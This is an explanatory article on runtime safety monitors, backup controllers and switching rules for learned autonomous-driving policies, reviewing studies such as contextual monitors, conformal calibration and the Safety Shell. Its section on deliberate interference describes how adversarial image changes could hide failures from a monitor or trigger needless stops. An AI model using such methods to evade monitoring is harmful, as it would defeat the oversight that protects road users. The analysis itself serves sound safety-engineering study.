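Most switches are unnecessary under any rule that reacts to a single alarm. About 100 of roughly 109 switches are false alarms, even though the alarm is right in 99% of ordinary cases, because ordinary cases outnumber hard ones by about a thousand to one. The backup therefore spends most of its time in situations that the learned policy would have handled, so how well it drives in them matters as much as how well it handles emergencies.

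These totals do not include d. At the lower figure, the either rule makes about 200 more switches than the both rule and prevents about one more harm. The extra switches are worthwhile only if a harm is at least 190 times as bad as a switch, which is surely true of an injury but perhaps not of a scraped bumper.

### A monitor that learns which controller suits which context

A system that wants to follow the expected-cost rule has to estimate p and q from what it can observe. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, do this for several learned controllers at once. Their simulated car has up to 15 neural networks that can drive it and a slower fail-safe controller. The monitor observes the context, such as the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction and the distance to the next car. It then estimates the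 probability that each network would violate a safety specification:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_c \cdot \xi}}$$

ξ is a list of numbers that describes the context, and θ_c is a list of weights for controller c. The monitor multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. A sum of −4 gives a 1.8% probability of a violation, and a sum of −2 gives 11.9%. The monitor chooses the network with the lowest probability. If that probability exceeds a set limit, the fail-safe takes over.

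Luque-Cerpa and colleagues treat learning these weights as a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing, and in the contextual version the best machine depends on the circumstances. In each round of training, the program picks the combination of network and context whose outcome is most uncertain. It runs that network in a simulation, records whether there was a violation and updates the weights. This avoids running simulations whose outcomes it can already predict.

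The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the difference between the violation probability of the chosen controller and that of the best one, in the context where this difference is largest. After T rounds, the regret is at most a constant times:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\log T)^2}{T}}$$

This expression is about 0.22 for the 1,000 rounds used in the main experiments and about 0.014 for a million rounds. The guarantee therefore shows that the choice improves with training, but not that the accident rate is low. If every network is dangerous in fog, choosing the best of them gives zero regret, but the car is still dangerous in fog. The guarantee also requires that the violation probabilities follow the formula above.

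Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave the fail-safe out of the comparison. They assume that it is safe and use it whenever the lowest violation probability among the other controllers exceeds a constant. This is the expected-cost rule with q and d/H held constant. A natural extension would be to learn weights for the fail-safe too, so that the monitor could avoid it in contexts where slow driving is dangerous.

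### Results in two simulated driving tasks

They tested the monitors in CARLA. In the first task, the networks had to keep the car in its lane behind another vehicle. In the second, the networks also had to control the car's speed and avoid cars and pedestrians in a city. A drive counted as a success if the car never left its lane for more than 30 simulation steps and, in the second task, also never crashed. They tested each method on 500 drives.

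The monitor helped most when each network had been trained in only one kind of condition. Averaging the outputs of 15 of these networks led to violations in more than half of the lane-keeping drives and almost 90% of the city drives. Choosing one network by context improved the success rate by around 30%, even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the success rate reached at most 80% in lane keeping and 70% in the city.

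The advantage was smaller or absent in other settings. When many test contexts were unlike anything the specialists had trained on, every method without the fail-safe failed in more than half of the drives. A mixture of experts, in which a network adjusts the weight of each controller to the context, did slightly better than the monitor at lane keeping. When all the controllers had trained on the full range of conditions, a plain average was also slightly better at lane keeping, because the controllers differed too little for choosing between them to help much. In the city, after the controllers had trained on more data, the monitor did better than both the mixture of experts and the plain average.

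Using 15 networks instead of one raised the lane-keeping success rate by only 3%, but it greatly reduced needless use of the fail-safe at the same threshold, because the monitor was more likely to assign high confidence to at least one network. In the city task, a neural-network monitor trained on random simulations eventually had a higher success rate than the monitor using a simpler formula, but by then its false-alarm rate was about 47%, while the simpler monitor still had no false alarms.

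The monitor can distinguish only situations that differ in the chosen features. In the city task, the features include the distance to the nearest visible car but not that car's speed or direction, so a car waiting at a red light and one about to run it could produce the same context. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave the use of past states in contexts to future work. For the junction case, the monitor would also need something like the limit rule's movement predictions.

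### Blending the two outputs

A system can also combine the commands of both controllers instead of choosing one. Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, call this weighted Simplex. They built a small indoor car with a neural network for steering and a rule-based controller that detects lane markings. The network was safer on straight sections and the rule-based controller in bends, so neither could serve as the trusted backup that the original Simplex design requires.

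In the simple version, the car compares the two steering commands. If they are close, it follows the network and speeds up. If they differ by more than a threshold, it slows down and steers by a weighted average, with 0.8 on the network's command and 0.2 on the other. For example, if the network's command is 10 degrees and the other is 30, the car steers at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 degrees. In the second version, the car learns by trial and error how to adjust the weights and its speed. It gains points for driving fast and loses them for drifting from the centre of the track. The network's weight ended up at about 0.95 on straights and 0.8 in bends.

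Ramakrishna and colleagues report 40% fewer boundary crossings with fixed weights than with the network alone, and 60% fewer with learned weights. The car also slowed down when the controllers disagreed, which may explain part of the reduction. The comparison at each speed is uncertain too, because the counts may cover different amounts of driving. The single controllers drove ten laps at each constant speed, whereas the researchers sorted the weighted versions' crossings by speed afterwards. The extra calculations also lengthened each control cycle from about 80 to 130 milliseconds.

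Blending also has the same problem as averaging an ensemble's steering angles at the hay bale. Suppose the car must pass at least 1.5 metres to the left or right of the bale's centre. One controller plans to pass 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right, so both plans are safe. With a weight of 0.8 on the left-hand plan and 0.2 on the right-hand plan, the car would pass 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 metres to the left and hit the bale. It would hit the bale with any weight between 0.125 and 0.875 on the left-hand plan.

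The average of two safe actions is guaranteed to be safe only if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that every action between two safe ones is also safe. If braking at 4 m/s² and at 6 m/s² are both safe, braking at 5 m/s² normally is too. But an obstacle splits the safe actions into two groups, with dangerous actions between them. Timing can also create such a split. A car may be able to cross a junction ahead of another vehicle or stop before the junction, but a compromise between the two would leave it in the other vehicle's path.

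*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) warns that a fixed formula for combining human and automatic control of a robot can take two safe inputs and "blend the two into a collision". *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such collisions in simulation when the operator and the robot aimed for opposite sides of an obstacle, even with a nearly perfect human operator. Lane keeping rarely has this problem, because a steering angle between two safe ones is usually safe too, so the indoor results are weak evidence for blending around obstacles. A designer who wants to blend should at least run the safety checks on the combined path and follow one controller alone if that path fails.

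### Estimating rare harms

The main objection to the expected-cost rule, which also applies to the lower-bound test, is that p and q are hardest to estimate for rare events. Even after 10 harms in 10,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which in driving might mean separate thresholds for junctions and motorways.

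The guarantee for the contextual monitor has the same weakness. Its constant includes the square root of a number κ, which is at least 1/(P(1 − P)) for every violation probability P that the model allows. This minimum is 4 at P = 0.5 and about 1,000 at P = 0.001. The increase makes the guarantee roughly 16 times weaker, and compensating for it takes about 250 times as many rounds, ignoring small logarithmic effects. The guarantee therefore weakens as violations become rare enough for the system to drive on public roads.

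Supporters can reply that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it is enough to know which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the threshold is 0.003, the rule makes the same choice whether p is 0.05 or 0.5. Mistakes near the threshold also add little expected cost, because a wrong choice adds only the difference between the two options' expected costs, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show. With d/H at 0.001, leaving the policy in charge when p is 0.004 adds an expected cost of 0.001H, the same as one needless switch.

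A large mistake raises the expected extra cost much more. If the monitor estimates p at 0.002 when it is really 0.5, that cost is nearly 500 times as high. This can happen when a confident policy enters the junction in front of a driver running a red light. The reply therefore works when the monitor's estimates are noisy, but not when the monitor fails to detect the danger at all.

Setting a fixed threshold also requires assumptions about the backup and the cost of switching, though designers usually don't write them down. Some of the missing numbers are easier to obtain than others. In the example, the choice between the either rule and the both rule depends on whether the backup causes harm in more than 0.73% of ordinary cases. If 410 needless switches in a row end without harm, developers can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The either rule would produce that many needless switches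 in about 21,000 encounters. Failures that neither alarm catches are much harder to count because the example has only one in 100,000 encounters. Even that figure is the product of two miss rates, which assumes that the alarms are independent.

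## Whether warning signals catch the failures that matter

The example with two alarms assumed that each alarm catches 90% of the hard cases. All four views need a signal about that good. Researchers have tested many warning signals, and the results depend heavily on what they count as a failure.

### How to judge a monitor

Overall accuracy, the share of all situations that a monitor judges correctly, is of little use here. In the earlier example, the policy would cause harm in 10 of 10,000 encounters, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. The share of failures caught and the share of harmless situations that set off an alarm are better measures. But the share of failures caught can also mislead when failures come in several kinds. If 990 of 1,000 recorded failures are cars drifting out of their lane and 10 involve pedestrians, a monitor that catches every drift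 but none of the pedestrian failures still catches 99% of failures.

Warning time matters as well. An alarm one second before impact technically catches the failure, but a car that starts braking then, from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², still hits the obstacle at 12 m/s.

Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC makes monitors easy to compare because it doesn't require a threshold. But a car needs a threshold to decide when to switch to the backup controller, and one chosen on one set of data may work badly on another.

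*RESCUE* (2026) found this with robot arms instead of cars. One monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 26.5% in use. A second, which counts the steps since the robot last made progress, had an AUROC of 0.979, but this fell to 0.637 after a correction for run length, and its alarms tended to come too late to save much. A third had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good, by the study's estimate.

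### Ranking policies is easier than catching failures

Some of the better evidence linking uncertainty to failure concerns whole policies rather than single moments. Developers often compare policies offline by measuring how much their outputs differ from an expert's in recorded drives. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested how well such measures predict a policy's performance when it is driving and its small errors can build up. They made 82 variants of one policy, TransFuser, and scored them in simulation by multiplying the share of each route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other violations.

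Their own measure gives more weight to errors that the policy makes while it is uncertain. In its simplest form it is:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\, e_i$$

Here e_i is the policy's error at recorded moment i, u_i is the variance of its outputs over repeated runs with dropout, and γ sets how much the variance counts. With γ = 1, an error of 0.1 at a variance of 4 counts as much as an error of 0.4 at a variance of 1. This measure's correlation with the driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. With an ensemble instead of dropout, the correlation rose to 0.80.

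A correlation of 0.69 accounts for a little under half of the variation in driving scores. Some policy variants drove with dropout switched on to make them worse, which may also have strengthened the correlation by widening the range of scores. When Aich and colleagues drove a small real car around a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted error followed the driving score more closely than the weighted error did.

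The result can help a developer choose which policy to deploy, so it mainly supports the view that a learned policy should be validated first. It is weaker evidence for the trust rule. Suppose one policy is uncertain 10 times an hour and another 100 times, and each crashes in 2% of those moments. A developer comparing average uncertainty would see that the second policy is worse, but if an alarm sounded at every uncertain moment, 98% of the alarms would be false with either policy.

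### Monitors on end-to-end driving policies

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) monitored VAD, a policy that plans the next three seconds of driving from camera images, at 5,119 individual moments from recorded drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. About 31% of the plans failed by this definition.

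Two novelty scores measured how unlike the training data the network's internal activity was. Their AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.53, about what chance would give. Small monitors trained on examples of failure did far better. One that used the network's internal planning signals reached 0.84, and another that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.90. If this second monitor had handed over the fifth of moments it rated most likely to end in failure, the failure rate in the remaining moments would have been 17%, compared with 31% across all moments. A perfect monitor handing over the same share would have lowered the rate to 14%.

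But these figures mostly reflect differences from the human's path. No monitor scored above about 0.70 at detecting plans that came within a metre of another road user, which is closer to what a safety monitor has to catch. Advani and colleagues also tried to predict when the planned heading would end up more than 10 degrees from the human's. Their best monitor scored 0.925, but largely by distinguishing turns, where such errors are common, from straight roads, where they are rare. The driving command alone scored 0.795 for the same reason. Within sharp curves, where most of these errors happen, every monitor was close to chance.

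These results count against the simplest form of the trust rule, which tests for novelty. They are more favorable to the expected-cost view, which needs an estimate of the chance of harm, because a monitor trained on failures can provide a rough one. However, VAD never drove in these tests, so they do not show how many of the failed plans would have ended in harm.

Some newer policies produce a written explanation with each path, which a monitor can also check. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because the scene did not support them. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path did not match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

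Even a perfect check for mismatches would have caught only seven of the nine unsafe paths, and it would have raised false alarms on 19 of the 91 safe ones. Because there were just nine unsafe paths, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. The automatic monitors Yu and colleagues built were less accurate than this perfect check.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested monitors while a policy, SparseDriveV2, drove 160 simulated routes. Half of the routes were similar to its training and half had unfamiliar hazards. One monitor slowed the car when the policy's scores did not clearly favour one candidate path. Another braked when the car broke the minimum distances set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The study's proposed system checks each path against a set of rules. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as passing the obstacle or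 reversing.

| Set-up | Success rate, familiar routes | Success rate, unfamiliar routes | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75.0% | 52.5% | 66.7 |
| With uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 67.6 |
| With minimum-distance rule | 66.2% | 45.0% | 69.5 |
| With path checks and new manoeuvres | 82.5% | 85.0% | 80.7 |

The uncertainty monitor and the minimum-distance rule both raised the driving score slightly but lowered the success rate, probably because braking prevented some violations but also left the car stuck. In one run with a related braking method, the car avoided a crash and then stalled until time ran out. In other runs, the warning was too brief to trigger any intervention.

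These results favour the expected-cost view over both single-alarm rules, because the value of an alarm depended heavily on what the car did next. However, they come from one drive per route, and the winning system's developers also set up its competitors. That system takes seconds to choose a new manoeuvre, which is too slow for a car running a red light.

### A detector that had never encountered yellow lines

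Another way to build a monitor is to train it on a very large collection of failures. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did this for a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a simple formula converts these estimates into steering. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds, used the results to label 240,000 images as safe or unsafe, and trained an image classifier on them.

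These labels are based on what happens to the aircraft, not on the size of the network's error. In some positions the aircraft recovered from a large error, while in others a small error took it off the runway. Disagreement among an ensemble of five networks was also a poor guide to danger, because all five agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous positions and disagreed in some harmless ones. This is evidence against the trust rule, at least when distrust is measured by ensemble disagreement.

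The training images were taken on three runways in the morning and at night. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the classifier on evening images from those runways and two new ones, and it caught an average of 98% of the unsafe images. But one test runway had yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. The lines confused the steering network, and the classifier predicted these failures poorly. Temporary lane markings at roadworks could affect a car's monitor in the same way.

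The yellow lines were both unfamiliar and dangerous, so a novelty score might have helped the classifier. A designer could use the score and the classifier together, but the system would then raise extra alarms whenever something new is harmless.

### Setting a threshold from recorded failures

A monitor's score still needs a threshold, and conformal calibration can set one with a known limit on missed failures. Engineers record failures in the conditions where the system will operate and note the warning score for each. They choose one of the lowest scores as the threshold, and the alarm goes off at that score or above.

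Suppose there are 99 recorded failures and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined list. The monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the five lowest, which has a probability of at most 5%. In general, for n failures and a threshold at the k-th lowest score:

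$$P(\text{missed failure}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

This reasoning requires no knowledge of how the network works. With 19 recorded failures, the threshold for a 5% limit would have to be the lowest score among them. With fewer than 19, only a monitor that always sounds the alarm can meet that limit.

The 5% miss rate is an average over the sets of 99 failures that the engineers might have recorded. About one set in twenty would give a threshold that misses 9% or more of failures. The calculation also puts no limit on false alarms. If the score were pure noise, a threshold set the same way would still catch about 95% of failures, because the alarm would go off in about 95% of situations.

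The condition about the distribution is harder to meet. Chakraborty and colleagues set their threshold to catch 99.5% of unsafe images. On the test images, the monitor caught 99.2% on average. On one new runway in clear weather it caught 98.1%, so it missed almost four times as many unsafe images as planned. On the other new runway it caught 99.9%, but more than a quarter of all images set off false alarms. When the researchers added images from the test conditions to the calibration data, the average rose to 99.5%, but overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.3%.

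A guarantee for single images also does not carry over to a whole drive, in which the monitor makes thousands of decisions about very similar images. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, solve this by taking only one score from each recorded run, at the first moment when the error in the estimated position or heading exceeds a set limit. Unlike the moments within a run, the runs are independent of each other.

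### A fallback that does not need the failed camera

Sinha and colleagues combined this monitor with a controller that plans two series of commands at every step, one that continues the task and one that brings the vehicle to a safe state. Both start with the same command, so if the alarm goes off at the next step, the vehicle can still switch to the second plan. The second plan relies only on measurements that do not come from the failed perception network.

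One simulation shows why this affects normal operation too. A drone has to cross a busy road, and if its camera fails, its only safe option is to land beside the road. The controller slows the drone on the near side and lets it cross only after finding a plan to reach safe ground on the far side. With a simpler controller that looks for a landing place only after the failure, the drone lands on the road.

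For the combined system, they prove that the probability of a missed perception failure is at most:

$$\delta + \frac{1}{F+1} + D$$

δ is the chosen tolerance, F is the number of failures in the calibration runs, and D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. With a tolerance of 5% and 99 recorded failures, the limit is 6% as long as conditions stay the same. If a fifth of the failures in use were of a kind that never occurred in calibration, D would be at least 0.2 and the limit would rise to at least 26%.

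Sinha and colleagues tested the system on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They had trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but in the tests rain or snow could begin during a run. The warning score came from a second network that reconstructs each camera image and does so poorly when the image is unfamiliar. The backup controller used the aircraft's speed sensor and braked to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs at various tolerances. The share of missed failures stayed below the limit at every tolerance. False alarms were close to zero at a tolerance of 5%, and no aircraft left the runway at 10%.

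In this study, a false alarm is a stop in a run where the perception error never exceeded its limit. Under the definition used for driving, a stop is also a false alarm if the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without it. More than 80% of the stopped aircraft would have left the runway, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary under that definition.

This is the best result for the trust rule among these studies, and it came from a novelty score, the kind of signal that was useless on VAD. The results probably differ because the failures had different causes. Heavy rain changes the whole image and directly damages the perception network's estimates, whereas a bad plan at a junction can come from an ordinary image. The calibration runs also included the same kinds of weather as the tests, and stopping on an empty runway is safer than stopping in traffic.

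### Failures that the policy and the monitor share

A monitor that uses the learned policy's own perception, as in *InterFuserDVS*, cannot react to a pedestrian that the perception system has missed. Conformal calibration can't solve this, because it adjusts the warning threshold, and a lower threshold helps only if the danger affects the monitor's score.

The studies above show signs of this problem. Advani and colleagues gave a monitor VAD's own internal representation of nearby road users, and it predicted near-collisions no better than a monitor with no information about those road users. In one explanation that Yu and colleagues examined, the car was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was actually in the next lane. A path that matches a mistaken explanation like this one still passes a consistency check.

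Shared failures also undermine the earlier calculation for two alarms, which assumed that they fail independently and so both miss only 1% of hard cases. If half of each alarm's misses instead come from the same undetected road users, both alarms miss about 5.3% of hard cases. Handing over control when either alarm fires would then let through more than five times as many failures as the designer expected.

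One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors and detector. But the two detectors will sometimes disagree, and the monitor often cannot determine which one is right. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both.

In *AutoAgent0*, checking the policy's paths against rules cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but successful routes fell from 63.4% to 60%. The developers then added a separate detector, cross-checks between camera and lidar, and a model that looks for false detections. Collisions fell further, to 0.05 per route, and successful routes rose to 74%. Independent perception therefore reduced both missed dangers and needless braking here, but only because the system tried to resolve disagreements instead of braking at each one.

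When the full system used exact information from the simulator instead of its own perception, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, which eliminated about 40% of the unsuccessful routes. Most of the unsuccessful routes must therefore have had some other cause, although *AutoAgent0* describes perception as the main remaining bottleneck. The system also intervened more often with exact information, about 26 times per kilometre compared with 20. Separate sensors help the limit rule most, since its checks can be no more accurate than the measured positions of other road users.

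### Deliberate interference

The failures discussed so far are accidental. Chakraborty and colleagues describe small, deliberate changes to an image that cause a network to make large mistakes. An attacker can try to hide a failure from the car's monitor, so that the learned policy keeps control when it should not, or trigger false alarms, so that the car stops for no reason. An attacker can therefore target the switch between the controllers even if both controllers work well.

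No threshold protects against both an attacker who wants to stop the car and one who wants to hide a failure. Under the either rule, an attacker can force a stop by setting off one alarm but must suppress both to hide a failure. Under the both rule, an attacker must set off both alarms to force a stop but can hide a failure by suppressing one. Independent sensors make hiding a failure harder, but they also add another input through which someone could trigger a stop.

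Conformal calibration gives no protection either, because an attacker chooses the situation rather than drawing it from the recorded distribution. A monitor could meet its 5% limit in every test and still miss every failure designed to evade it. On the expected-cost view, an attack that provokes stops makes each false alarm more harmful, because the attacker can choose the moment when a stop is most dangerous, for instance when a lorry is close behind.

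## Whether the backup is safer, when it should take over and when it should hand back

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the backup can handle the situation it takes over. In the seven runs of the red-light experiment where the car hit a tree or a fence, the monitor had detected a real danger, but the backup planned a sharper turn than the car could make. Even a good backup fails if it takes over too late. The car also loses the benefit of the learned policy if the backup never hands control back.

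### Backups that make things worse

The simplest backup brakes to a stop. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is not safe.

Engineers keep backup controllers simple so that their behaviour is easier to predict. But a scene that the learned policy can't handle, such as a partly blocked junction with people crossing, may also be too complex for a simple planner. If so, the backup takes over mostly in the situations it handles worst, and a test of its average driving will overstate how well it performs after a handover. To find out how often it causes harm, developers would have to test it from the positions and speeds at which the monitor hands over control.

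In one experiment, the backup sometimes performed much worse than the policy it was meant to protect. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, paired a learned policy that drives from three cameras with a backup autopilot that gets the positions of traffic signs from the CARLA simulator. Each controller drove each of four tracks 30 times. The autopilot finished every run on the downtown track, where the learned policy finished none. On the suburban track, the learned policy failed only once, but the autopilot never reached the end. A conventional Simplex system, which switches to the backup and stays there, also failed all 30 runs there. Luo and colleagues call conventional Simplex the safest of the switching systems they tested, but their own suburban results contradict that.

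A backup that usually works can also be wrong for a particular situation. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes how a system's only backup can stop working when conditions change or the sensors reveal a new obstacle. For example, if the backup can only brake in its lane and a lorry is close behind, a monitor that tests only that backup will find no safe option, even if the hard shoulder is empty. The system may then intervene needlessly or have a crash that another manoeuvre would have avoided. The paper's remedy is to simulate several candidate policies in parallel.

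*AutoAgent0* gives its backup a small library of manoeuvres, which includes braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle and reversing. A program calculates each path from the geometry of the scene, and the path is then checked against fixed rules. If it fails, the vision-language model uses the reason for the failure to adjust the manoeuvre or choose another. Most of the routes that this system newly completed had previously ended in collisions. But in some cases where the car avoided a collision, it ended up standing still because no manoeuvre in the library passed the rules.

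### Switching early or late

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead, and its backup can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so it can drive another 20 metres first, which takes one second. This is the last safe intervention time, the time left before the backup must act if the car is still to avoid the danger. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, speed v and braking b, it is:

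$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{1}{v}\left(d - \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)$$

If the backup brakes at once, a deceleration of 4.4 m/s² is enough. After half a second it needs 5.7 m/s², and after one second it needs the full 8 m/s². If it waits another half second, the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h. These figures ignore delays in the computer and brakes. If they take 0.3 seconds to respond, only 0.7 seconds remain for the decision.

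Switching early makes the intervention gentler and leaves room for error. But many alarms are false or temporary, which is a reason to wait. The detector may report a pedestrian in one image and not in the next, or the learned policy may notice the obstacle slightly late and brake by itself. In this example, a monitor that waits half a second avoids some needless switches, and the car can still stop in time.

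However, the system only estimates how much time is left. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop, and the one second shrinks to a quarter of a second. If the obstacle is a person walking toward the car, the time is even shorter. Waiting is therefore safest where the system can accurately estimate its braking and the obstacle's movement, which is also where false alarms should be least common.

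The right moment to switch also depends on what the backup will do next. If it will slow down smoothly and continue the journey, switching disrupts little, so it makes sense to switch early. An emergency stop is very disruptive, so it makes sense to delay it while the car can still stop in time. A system with both kinds of backup needs a different threshold for each.

### The Safety Shell

Hanselaar and colleagues built the Safety Shell around this idea. The car has two or more complete driving systems, called channels, each able to continue the journey. Each channel has its own planner and its own set of detected objects and predicted movements. The designers want the channels to differ, because identical channels would make the same mistakes.

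About ten times a second, the system tests every channel's plan against every channel's view. If channel 1 has missed a pedestrian, its plan looks safe in its own view but leads to a collision in that of channel 2. The risk at each future moment is the sum, over the possible bad events, of the probability of the event multiplied by its severity:

$$R = \sum_{E} P_E\,S_E$$

The severity of a collision with a vehicle or a person ranges from 1 to 2, depending on impact speed. In the simulations, a plan was unacceptable if its risk reached 0.25 at any moment in any view. A 25% chance of the mildest such collision would therefore rule out a plan, as would a 12.5% chance of the most severe. The researchers chose this threshold based on what felt unreasonable to them.

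If a plan is unacceptable, the system calculates its last safe intervention time. It tests paths in which the vehicle follows the plan for a while and then brakes as hard as possible, and finds the latest time to start braking that keeps the risk below the threshold in every view. This method also works for moving obstacles, for which the simple formula is not enough.

Each channel also has a preference score in seconds, called its consideration time. An alternative channel may take over only if its own plan is safe and the time left on the current plan has fallen to the alternative's score. In the simulations, the scores were 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds for channels 1, 2 and 3. If channel 1 drives toward a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, channel 2 can take over when the obstacle is 55 metres away. If channel 2 has no safe plan, channel 3 can take over at 45 metres. If neither has a safe plan,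 the emergency braking starts at 33 metres, with 0.4 seconds left to cover delays.

Hanselaar and colleagues derive initial scores from comfort. If a channel should never have to brake harder than a, and the emergency manoeuvre brakes at b, the score is the difference between the two stopping distances divided by the speed:

$$t_C = \frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)$$

At 20 m/s with b at 8 m/s², a limit of 3.5 m/s² gives 1.6 seconds and a limit of 4.5 m/s² gives 1.0 seconds. The design can also lower the score of a channel that has recently produced many unsafe plans, but the researchers left this feature off in their short tests.

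In one simulated run, channel 1 placed a pedestrian far from the road, while channel 2 correctly placed them near the kerb and about to cross. At first, channel 1's plan had 1.6 seconds left, more than channel 2's score of 1.5, so channel 1 kept control and had a chance to correct itself. A tenth of a second later, it still had not corrected itself and its time left had fallen to 1.5 seconds, so channel 2 took over and continued the journey.

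### Safety and uninterrupted driving

The researchers compared the Safety Shell with a single unprotected channel and three rival designs. The first checks the plan against a second view and has a simple backup that stops the car. The second plans only through space that both views show as free, and otherwise stops. The third checks the plan against three views and replaces dangerous commands with fixed responses, such as braking, from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

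They inserted ten kinds of error into simulated driving, mostly at 8 to 25 m/s. These included wrong predictions, missed or misplaced objects, dangerous plans and nonexistent pedestrians. Apart from these errors, every view accurately predicted every object's movement for three seconds. The Safety Shell's third channel could drive at no more than 50 km/h, because a manufacturer would probably not pay for three equally capable systems.

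The table gives results for missed objects and for a nonexistent pedestrian in the car's lane. "Completed" means the share of runs in which the car reached its goal in reasonable time.

| Design | Collisions, object missed by one channel | Completed | Collisions, object missed by two channels | Completed | Completed with nonexistent pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second view, simple backup | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
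| Shared free space, simple backup | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Three views, fixed responses | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The unprotected channel collided every time it missed an object. The two-channel Safety Shell was no safer than its two-view rivals in these tests, and all of them crashed when both views missed the same object. Adding a third view prevented those crashes, and worked equally well in the design with fixed responses. The extra planners reduced interruptions to driving because they could find a way around an obstacle that the first planner had ignored. They also made false alarms less harmful. In the test with a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane, the Safety Shell's peak braking averaged 0.2 m/s², compared with 8 m/s² for the first and third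 rivals.

Two channels can also block each other. In another test, one channel missed a pedestrian in the car's lane and the other missed a car alongside, so each channel's plan looked dangerous in the other's view. The two-channel Safety Shell braked hard, let the other car pass and then drove around the pedestrian. The design with shared free space handled this more smoothly because it combined the two views before planning.

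These results show that the switching logic works when at least one channel is right, but not how often one would be right on a road, because the researchers chose which channels failed. The researchers acknowledge that no method exists to measure how different two channels are or how many hidden faults they share. In crowded streets, the cross-checks might also reject every plan. If all the options are dangerous, the Safety Shell uses its emergency manoeuvre even if one channel's plan would cause less harm.

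The comparison also favours the Safety Shell because the first rival could never return control after a stop in the simulation, which is partly why it completed no runs. Hanselaar and colleagues say the rival's designers could add this ability, which would narrow the gap.

### Why the backup used to keep control

In the original Simplex design, the system disabled the new controller after a dangerous command, and a person had to enable it again. That made sense in a factory, because the dangerous command was evidence of a bug that would persist until someone fixed it. An engineer could come and do that while the trusted controller kept the plant running.

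A car is different because a learned policy may fail at one junction and drive well for the next hundred miles. If the backup is slow, a single false alarm could slow the rest of the journey, and if the backup always stops, the journey ends there. Handing control back to the policy, which the technical literature calls reverse switching, solves this. But the system has to detect when the danger has passed, and there must be reason to expect that the policy will not repeat the mistake.

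*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) covers both when the backup should take over and when it should hand back. The monitor takes control from the learned policy by the original Simplex rule. The paper proposes two tests for returning control. One simulates the learned policy for several steps and hands back control only if none of its commands would trigger another takeover. The other requires the vehicle to be well clear of the takeover boundary.

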